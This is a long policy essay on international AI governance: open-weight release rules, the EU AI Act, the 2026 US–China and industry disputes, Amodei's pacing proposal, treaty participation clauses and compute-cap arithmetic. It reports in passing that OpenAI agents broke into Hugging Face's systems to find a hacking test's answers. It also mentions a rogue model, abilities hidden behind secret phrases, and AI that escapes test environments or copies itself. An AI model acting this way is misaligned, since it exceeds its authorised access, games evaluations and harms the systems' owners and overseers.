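The same test can give different results for the same weights. Suppose a model passes if an ordinary user cannot get it to break into a company's network. A closed model could pass because its developer filters requests and bans suspicious accounts. The same model would fail if its developer planned to publish the weights, since users could remove the filters. A neutral rule can therefore be stricter for open models in practice, as long as testers examine each model in the form its users will have.

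**Stricter limits for open models** go further, and the case for them rests on mistakes. Say a test wrongly passes one dangerous model in 50. A seller of closed models notices the misuse and withdraws the model after two months. A published model stays useful to attackers for 24 months, until defenders have caught up. The expected exposure per dangerous model is

- closed: 2 × 1/50 = 0.04 months
- open: 24 × 1/50 = 0.48 months

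To bring the open model's risk down to the closed one's, testers would have to cut their error rate from one in 50 to one in 600. They are unlikely to manage that, so they might instead leave a margin by lowering the permitted level of ability. This would also hold back harmless models, whose benefits would have lasted just as long, which is a good reason to keep the margin narrow. For models within the margin, waiting makes sense because a developer can still publish the weights next year but cannot take them back once they are published.

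**Staged release** uses that difference. The developer first sells access, then gives the weights to verified researchers, and publishes them only if nothing alarming has happened. Özcan and colleagues model the middle stage on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data to approved scientists under security conditions. Researchers could also study a model's inner workings on the developer's computers without receiving the weights. Zvi, in the weekly AI newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, recommends this for getting the safety benefits of open models, but warns that it still carries some risk of a leak. Staged release is harder for a small developer, which may not have the chips to serve customers. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never reach the last stage.

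An exemption for models below a capability threshold would keep start-ups and universities free of the agreement's requirements. Amodei supports one, and an agreement seems unlikely to survive without it, given the number of models. But a threshold based on compute would miss distilled models, and one based on ability would require at least a quick screening test to show whether a model falls below it.

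These designs can be combined. A large or unusually capable new model would get a quick screen, and most would need no further testing. Any model near the danger level would get the full test, with its safeguards removed if the developer wants to publish the weights. A model that failed without its safeguards could still be sold as a closed model if it passed with them, while one that came close to failing would be released in stages.

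### How the EU treats open models

The AI Act already contains an exemption for open models, with an upper limit. Providers of these models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. Under the Commission's guidelines, the licence may include proportionate safety restrictions but may not ban commercial use. Providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

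The exemption ends once a model counts as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider then has every obligation a closed developer has. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. It must also test the model against deliberate misuse and protect it from theft. It cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by promising safeguards.

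Some of these duties are hard to apply to published weights. Guarding a file against theft does little good once anyone can download it. Providers are also supposed to keep reducing risks for as long as the model is in use, but they cannot do so for copies they don't control. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Act's voluntary code of practice emphasizes work before release for this reason.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation and require its provider to reduce its risks, though the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" (European Commission, 2026). The Commission can also request a model's withdrawal, which could close an open model's official download page but cannot remove copies already downloaded. Providers run the required tests themselves and need no approval before publishing,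 so a dialogue may begin only after the weights are released. The threat of a fine can still make a company with European sales more careful beforehand.

Three features of the Act would cause trouble if an international agreement copied them. The Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which may leave out a hobbyist who posts weights. A developer that clearly excludes the EU from its distribution can also pass the provider's duties to whoever builds the model into a European product. Finally, the category depends on comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says that level is not fixed. As newer models improve, the provider of an older model can argue that the model no longer belongs in the category, even though a model that can break into a power station in 2027 will probably still be able to break into many of them in 2029.

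### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Governments and companies then took positions within days of each other.

On July 23, the 21 economies of APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum, endorsed open-source AI built with "strong security assurance". The United States and China signed the statement, which The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) describes as the first of its kind at ministerial level. The phrase does not commit the signatories to a particular test. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks it helps hesitant governments by letting them test open models before using them. A ban on publishing weights would be difficult to reconcile with the statement, but requiring a test before publication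 would be compatible with it.

The industry letter came out the next day with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of August 3. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, had joined over the first weekend, but Anthropic had not.

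The signatories argue that open weights spare smaller organisations the cost of training a model, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, they say that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Hugging Face said the same week that it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

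Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights and considered harmless open models a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are rarely legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory tests. The testing "would need to be global", and the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. Amodei thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

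Both sides have money at stake, though that doesn't show which is right. Anthropic sells closed models, and critics accuse it of wanting to protect them. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Zvi accuses the letter's signatories of wanting cheap models because they make the signatories' own products more valuable.

The two sides disagree less than their public quarrel suggested, since neither wants a ban and both accept that releasers lose control of the models they release. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants evidence of safety before release. Waiting for a demonstrated harm can be reasonable with a closed model, because the developer can then withdraw the model, but with an open model the protection would come only in time for the next one.

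This matters more for some model abilities than for others. In cybersecurity, a software company can immediately use a new model to find and fix its own flaws, so open access may help defenders considerably. In biology, Amodei warns that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years. Signatories could therefore reasonably set stricter limits for biology than for hacking.

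The White House took a different course. On August 4 it told leading AI companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to its new testing framework, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework was still unpublished, so the exact terms of the exemption are unclear. As a voluntary American scheme, it could hardly have compelled Moonshot to take part anyway, and CAISI can test a Chinese model once its weights are online. But the scheme exempts Chinese publishers of weights, which can't withdraw a model after release, while asking for tests from closed developers, which can.

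China may end up with more control over publication than the United States. On October 16 it proposed export licences for the weights and other core technology of its most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model needs a licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by October 20
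- at least two trillion weights, which four had, including Kimi K3
- a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance, safety or usage

The draft goes further for some abilities. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, China would prohibit the export of AI that is highly successful at running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself.

China's proposed AI export controls have broad exemptions for open source. They would not cover technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source development could go ahead once registered under "automatic licensing", according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs.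 The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly about protecting intellectual property.

It is not yet clear whether posting weights online would count as an export. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-sourcing. If it does, China will have a register of releases and a legal way to stop them, both of which a release rule needs. The draft also exempts published technology, which gives companies a reason to rush out their largest models before the final list takes effect. An agreement could avoid this by exempting only models published before the negotiations began.

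### Whether restrictions make the world less safe

Gomes argues that restricting open weights moves the danger instead of reducing it. If people cannot get models openly, they will use unofficial copies or turn to less regulated suppliers, and authorities will see less of what happens. The burden would be greatest in poorer countries. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips, so a downloaded model may be the only one a government can run under its own control.

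The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade bans on products that already exist. A release rule applies before the public has the model, so people have no unofficial version to turn to until someone leaks or steals the model or builds one that matches it.

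Displacement is a stronger objection to a rule that only some countries adopt. If the United States restricted its own open models and China did not, users would download Chinese ones. If both restricted models above the same danger level, users would have few sources for such a model. Displacement is therefore a better argument for wide coverage and a generous exemption for weaker models than for having no rule.

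Gomes also notes that the cheap fine-tuning attack worked on a closed OpenAI model, through the company's own fine-tuning service. Keeping weights closed is not enough to prevent the attack if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. But the developer can inspect the training examples or end the service, and it has no such control over a downloaded copy.

As an alternative, Gomes proposes chips that record how people use them and enforce rules. Older chips without these features would remain in use for years. For the most capable models, the proposal would also tie each running copy to approved hardware to prevent unauthorised duplication. Nobody could then freely download and run such a model, so Gomes's alternative would itself restrict open weights.

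The industry letter also argues that openness improves safety because outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, as they do in open-source software. Zvi replies that this mostly doesn't carry over to weights, because nobody can read them the way programmers read code. When researchers find a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers can keep the old one.

### Whether published weights make compliance easier to check

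Loke and Casper see an advantage in openness because anyone in the world can download an open-weight model and test whether it meets a standard. American and Chinese inspectors would not need to trust each other or enter each other's data centres, so open models could be a practical place for the two countries to start cooperating. Arguments about misuse tend to leave out this advantage.

Published weights help inspectors check a release rule much more than a compute cap. Both countries could test what the model can do by running the same tests on the same file and comparing the results. The file gives much less information about how the developer made the model. Inspectors can count the weights, but to calculate training compute they also need the number of word fragments in the training data. They cannot tell from the file whether the developer has a stronger model in-house, and they might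 miss an ability hidden behind a secret phrase.

Even for a rule on releasing weights, checks come too late if they begin only once the public can download the model. Inspectors could prove a breach with little doubt, and signatories could punish the developer, but anyone could already have downloaded it.

Signatories can keep most of the advantage by inspecting the weights before release. A developer that intends to publish its weights next month gives up little secrecy by showing them to foreign testers today, whereas a closed developer would be exposing its most valuable asset. CAISI could do the testing for the United States, and a government-linked think tank that has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks could do it for China. CAISI took three weeks with GLM-5.2, so 30 days' notice would probably be enough. The testers could record the file's digital fingerprint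 when they receive it, and on release day anyone could check that the developer had published the same model the testers examined.

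## Which states and companies have to join first

American and Chinese testers could start examining the same files without waiting for anyone else. A limit on training needs more members, and its drafters have to decide who must join at the start and who can join later. The founding group has to include everyone who could defeat the agreement from outside, but if it is too large, it takes years to assemble, and every government whose signature is indispensable can demand concessions.

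### Four proposed founding groups

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a wide coalition. They aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so both leading countries would have to join. They also expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China halt, so most other countries would have to join soon afterwards.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how an agreement to cap compute should end. As a pessimistic case, Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign while some states with much weaker developers stay outside. Because the danger would reach every country, Finke expects signatories to press the others to join, probably until every state that could host frontier development has done so.

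An agreement between NATO members and China would cover 11 of the 12 developers that Epoch AI found above the EU's compute threshold in mid-2025, all but Aramco in Saudi Arabia. But it would leave out much of the chip supply, because TSMC is in Taiwan and SK Hynix and Samsung are in South Korea. Taiwan would be hard to admit to a treaty, because China claims it and most states do not recognize it. One precedent is the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

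Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with America's allies. Countries would first adopt national rules for large training runs. An international agency would then grow out of the cooperation between the AI safety institutes of countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, and would check that each country applies its rules. Only countries that pass this check could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also train frontier models in a joint project, and the last phase of that project would be agreements with adversaries.

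Belfield can let adversaries join last because so few companies make AI chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear exports, has six to 59 manufacturers. If allied countries control those steps, they can decide who else trains frontier models. Belfield admits that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Since then, Moonshot has matched Grok 4 with perhaps an 86th of the compute, and Huawei has built a data centre that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. Allies could still slow China down, but they can no longer assume that China needs their chips to exceed a compute cap.

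Amodei would begin with the leading companies, then bring in democracies and finally authoritarian states. Each step needs the consent of more people than the last, so work can begin before the hardest negotiation. The drawback is that the first members would have to restrain themselves while the country most likely to overtake them joins last.

### The pacing proposal of September 2026

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that as recently as January 2026, Amodei thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September 12, he had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Amodei feared that within six to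 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

The first step in Amodei's plan is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The evaluators would work inside the company, as some bank supervisors do in the banks they oversee, and check both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic has unilaterally committed to this step. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that each side can verify the other's compliance. Amodei does not insist that the steps happen strictly in this order.

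For the third step Amodei lists four possible agreements, from the easiest to the hardest, as Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body
3. a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself
4. a slowdown of all frontier development, or a pause

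Which states and companies must join first depends on what the agreement requires. A ban on helping with biological weapons is useful with almost any membership, because each company that complies removes one source of help. A requirement to test models before release must cover everyone who releases a model near the danger level. A pause or a limit on the pace of development has to include China from the beginning, because its developers could otherwise overtake the signatories.

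The other companies endorsed less than the headlines suggested. Sam Altman matched Anthropic's concrete commitment by promising that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and he agreed that progress should be slower than it could be. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Musk and Hassabis did not match the commitment, and none of the three named a rate of progress their company would accept.

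American antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several companies agree to improve their products more slowly, their customers get worse products than competition would have given them, which is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. A company can slow down on its own without breaking this rule, and so can companies obeying a statute that requires all of them to slow down. Amodei therefore wants exemptions for specific kinds of coordination. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law to begin work on safety.

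Critics object to the antitrust exemption itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another structure for the companies' safety talks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that a handful of companies from one country would set the rules for everyone while protected by an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the evaluators are not independent enough, because a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This matters to companies outside the founding group because the same evaluators might later inspect them. The legal risk remained in November, when *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advised companies on how to reduce it.

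Regulation would avoid the antitrust problem and, as Amodei points out, bind companies that refuse to cooperate. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The spending condition would cover a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell, which California's revenue condition misses. But efficient developers that spend little, and developers abroad, could still escape the rules. Amodei accepts that legislation is slow, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his advice that companies set standards together in the meantime.

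President Trump rejected the idea within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Without the federal government, the second step has no exemption or law to support it.

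Beijing objected to its place in Amodei's AI slowdown plan, which asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, noted that Amodei seeks to widen the American lead over China while admitting that pacing AI development will eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the plan as an attempt to shut China out of global AI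 governance.

The charge of exclusion is only partly fair, since the third step is to invite China to join. But China would join after American companies and their allies had written the standards, and with fewer chips than it would otherwise have had. Amodei answers that if the United States held back and China secretly did not, China could come to dominate the world.

The New Indian Express compares the plan with a game-theory model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. Chips matter more in Gan's model, where a follower that gains them more slowly takes longer to overtake a paused leader. The two results are compatible because export controls can give the leader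 more time to respond to cheating without making the follower want an agreement. Beijing's reaction suggests that the controls may even make the follower less interested in one.

Supporters of a halt think the plan asks too little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November sequel by Anthropic's chief executive, again calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and still supports export controls. It proposes American legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would instead ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Either law would make the United States the only founding member. On the estimates given earlier, a Chinese developer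 would then catch up about six months to a year into a full American halt.

### What governments have agreed since

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. They created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House promised a further exchange by November in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither government accepted any limit on training or release. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

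CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, and perhaps a year and a half. That is about twice Epoch AI's average of seven months. But if Trump is right, the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei assumes. With an 18-month lead, the half-speed leader in the earlier example would stay ahead for five years instead of 23 months.

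When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, one of the measures Amodei had asked for, and China had protested. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the disagreements over chips as unresolved.

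One report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), says the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but it gives no terms. A single news aggregator is weak evidence for what would be the first such agreement between the two countries. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits. A fourth meeting should follow at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

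On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider group, calling for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the forum of the largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for the public good. None is yet a compute cap or a limit on pace, although the independent checks could become a release rule. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami summit.

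The compact is still a proposal, which leaders would agree on at their summit in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham concedes the world cannot wait that long. At the pace of 2026, an open-weight developer could match today's best closed models well before the summit. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's appeal with Trump's dismissal of guardrails in September.

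The G20's membership suits an AI agreement better than a grouping of NATO and China would. It includes the United States, China, South Korea, Japan, India and Saudi Arabia, as well as the Netherlands through the European Union. It does not include Taiwan, or Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign developers can rent chips. The G20 decides by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so an agreement would still need a treaty or national laws to make it binding.

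### Who stayed out of the companies' commitments

Companies have moved faster than governments, but no commitment has attracted all the leading developers. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Each company was to set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and to stop developing a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made a separate pledge through an industry alliance to set up safety teams, test their models and disclose more about them. In 2025, the EU published a code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

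| Company | Seoul, 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | EU code, as of August 2025 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Refused | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
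| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | Yes | No | No |

Z.ai is the only developer in the table that has joined both an international commitment and the Chinese one. Moonshot, which published the strongest open-weight model of late 2026, did not sign in Seoul and was not among the code's first signatories. So the companies that could most easily defeat a release rule by publishing weights have made few promises to anyone outside China.

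Meta refused to sign the EU code, but the AI Act still applies to it. A purely voluntary commitment has no such law behind it to bind companies that stay out. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD attended the White House event in September but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord covers OpenAI and Anthropic but not Microsoft and Amazon, which host much of the two developers' computing.

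The accord could lead to something stronger. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and that the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Codifying them would bring in Microsoft and Amazon, but not the Chinese developers unless Beijing passed a similar law.

### What participation clauses did in three treaties

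A government may hesitate to accept a limit before its rivals do. Treaties can address this with a minimum participation clause, which delays the obligations until a specified set or share of states has joined, so that no state has to accept the limit alone. The choice of states or share determines who can hold up the treaty, as three well-known examples show.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. All of them had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. The rule makes sense because one country that continues testing can give the others a reason to resume, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. India, which had already said it would not sign, objected to making the treaty depend on its consent. It blocked the text in the negotiating conference, so other countries had to take it to the UN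 General Assembly instead.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still had some effect. Its preparatory organisation built a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, and only North Korea carried out nuclear test explosions in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998.

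The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases, could take effect only after at least 55 states ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36% of those emissions, so when it pulled out in 2001, the others could reach at most 64%. Without Russia's 17%, they could have reached only 47%, and the protocol could not have taken effect.

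Russia used its leverage over the Kyoto Protocol to win concessions. Other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests, and the EU settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization in May 2004. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. The required 55% of emissions also excluded those of developing countries. China's ratification therefore counted only towards the required 55 states, and China had no emissions limit even after it became the largest emitter.

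**The Montreal Protocol** of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. No single small consumer could delay it, and it took effect on January 1, 1989, the earliest date its text allowed. China and India had not yet joined, but the founding members could then use trade measures and aid to draw in the remaining countries. Of the three rules, this one worked best, and a negotiator might reasonably want to copy it for AI.

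### Why AI needs an absolute limit

The first problem with applying such a clause to AI compute is that one country could meet the threshold alone. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which exceeds the thresholds of two thirds in the Montreal Protocol and 55% in the Kyoto Protocol. The United States and ten small countries that have no data centres could bring a Montreal-style treaty into force. China has about 10% of the compute, so the clause would need to require more than 90% to make China's membership necessary.

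The second problem is more serious and does not depend on which countries join. Under a compute cap, one completed training run may be enough to produce the model that the agreement was meant to prevent, so the signatories may gain almost nothing from controlling most of the world's chips. Partial participation is more useful for ozone-damaging chemicals, because each tonne of a given chemical does roughly the same harm wherever people use it. If countries with two thirds of consumption stop, and the others do not increase theirs, about two thirds of the new damage stops too.

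The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If an agreement had covered 99% of them, the remaining 1% could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

If the stock has since doubled every nine months, as quarterly sales have, it reached 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2026 and about 47 million in early December. This extrapolation fits the shipments of Google's supplier Broadcom. It implies worldwide sales of about eight million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, and Broadcom's two million would be a quarter of that, the same as Google's share of the stock.

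The table shows how long the chips outside an agreement would take to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at different levels of coverage. The last column assumes that growth continues at the same rate. If there are 47 million chips in total, the uncovered 1% is 470,000 chips, which would take only six days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Share of chips outside | 20 million chips (end of 2025) | 47 million chips (December 2026) | 300 million chips (December 2028) |
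|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 10 hours | 4 hours | 40 minutes |
| 10% | 35 hours | 15 hours | 2 hours |
| 1% | 14 days | 6 days | 23 hours |
| 0.1% | 5 months | 2 months | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 4 years | 20 months | 3 months |

These times overstate the danger because the chips outside an agreement would belong to many owners, most of whom would not want to pool them. No known engineering could support a run of a few hours on millions of chips, either. But the times also understate the danger, because a developer could take as long as the agreement lasts to finish a run.

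A fixed share therefore protects less as the world's stock grows. If signatories held 99.99% of the stock at both dates, outsiders would have needed four years at the end of 2025 but would need only three months at the end of 2028.

An absolute limit avoids this. Let C be the training compute that signatories want to keep out of reach and T the length of the agreement in seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the largest number of chips that can safely stay outside is

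U = C / (4 × 10¹⁴ × T)

For a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, U is about 4,000 chips if the agreement lasts two years and 1,600 if it lasts five. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the two-year limit falls to 40 chips. Better algorithms would lower all these limits. In December 2026, 4,000 chips were less than 0.01% of the world's stock.

A limit on pace can work with more chips outside the agreement, because staying at the frontier takes much more than one large training run, and 470,000 chips are only about a quarter of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A release rule hardly depends on the number of chips outside, because an outsider can distil a model with very few. Its participation clause should name the home governments of the leading publishers of model weights, who are now mainly in China, with others in the United States and France.

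Signatories could not make a 4,000-chip limit the condition for a compute cap to take effect, because nobody could certify that they had met it. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China has a range more than a million chips wide, hundreds of times the limit. A treaty that required proof might go as long without taking effect as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has.

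The cap could take effect once a short list of states had joined, and those states would then have a deadline for getting the amount of compute outside the agreement below the absolute limit. The United States and China have to be on the list because either could defeat the cap alone. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are strong candidates because signatories need to count new chips where companies make them. Each state added to the list gains the bargaining power that Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol, so states that only host data centres should be able to join later.

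Companies could put a similar condition in a joint commitment, so that each company's duties start once the others on a list have signed. That would reassure a company that fears slowing down alone. It would also look much more like an agreement between competitors than Anthropic's unilateral promise does, so the companies would probably need the antitrust exemption first.

Even a well-chosen list of states would soon become incomplete, because a country with no AI industry could afford 4,000 H100s, which cost around $125 million at 2025 prices.

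## Persuading outsiders to join and restricting those who do not

A country that buys 4,000 chips and stays outside a compute cap may be free-riding, taking the agreement's benefits without accepting its limits, rather than planning to build a dangerous model. Its people are safer when other countries limit their compute, whether or not their own government signs, and its data centres can take the customers that signatories turn away.

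### Why free-riding is hard to stop

The economist Scott Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, describes the problem with two payoffs. When z countries restrain themselves,

- a country outside the agreement gets bz
- a country inside it gets dz − c

Here c is the cost of restraint, b is what each member's restraint is worth to an outsider, and d is what it is worth to a member. Barrett assumes that c is larger than d, and that d is at least as large as b. A country that joins bears the cost c but gets back only a little of it, because most of the benefit of its restraint goes to others. Each country is therefore always better off staying out, even though every country would prefer a world in which all of them joined.

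No world government can make a country join or remain in a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing. This means that no member can gain by leaving, and that the others must want to carry out the punishment they have threatened. The simplest threat is to abandon the agreement. If b = d = 1 and c = 3, an agreement among four countries gives each member 1. If one leaves, the other three get nothing by continuing, so they may as well stop, and the threat is credible. An agreement among ten gives each member 7. If one leaves, the remaining nine still get 6 each by continuing, so they carry on, and the country that left gets 9 instead of 7.

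Barrett concludes that this threat can hold a large number of countries together only when they have little to gain from cooperating. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) similarly finds that stable climate coalitions have only two or three members if all countries are identical and nobody punishes outsiders.

AI fits this model only in part. In Barrett's formula, each member adds the same benefit, which is wrong for a compute cap that a single outsider can defeat. A government convinced that its own training run might kill its citizens has no reason to free-ride, and Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the risk. But a government that thinks the danger is small, or that it can stop just in time, is still tempted to free-ride. Companies are tempted too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that a developer would keep the profits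 if it succeeded but would not have to pay for the damage if it caused a catastrophe.

### What makes joining the better choice

With the numbers above, joining always leaves a country 2 worse off than staying out. Signatories can change this by offering a benefit worth more than 2 for joining or by making outsiders lose more than 2. The table shows a benefit of 3 for joining and, separately, a penalty of 0.4 that each member imposes on every outsider, for example through tariffs.

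| Existing members | Join, no incentives | Stay out, no incentives | Join with the benefit | Stay out with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4.8 |

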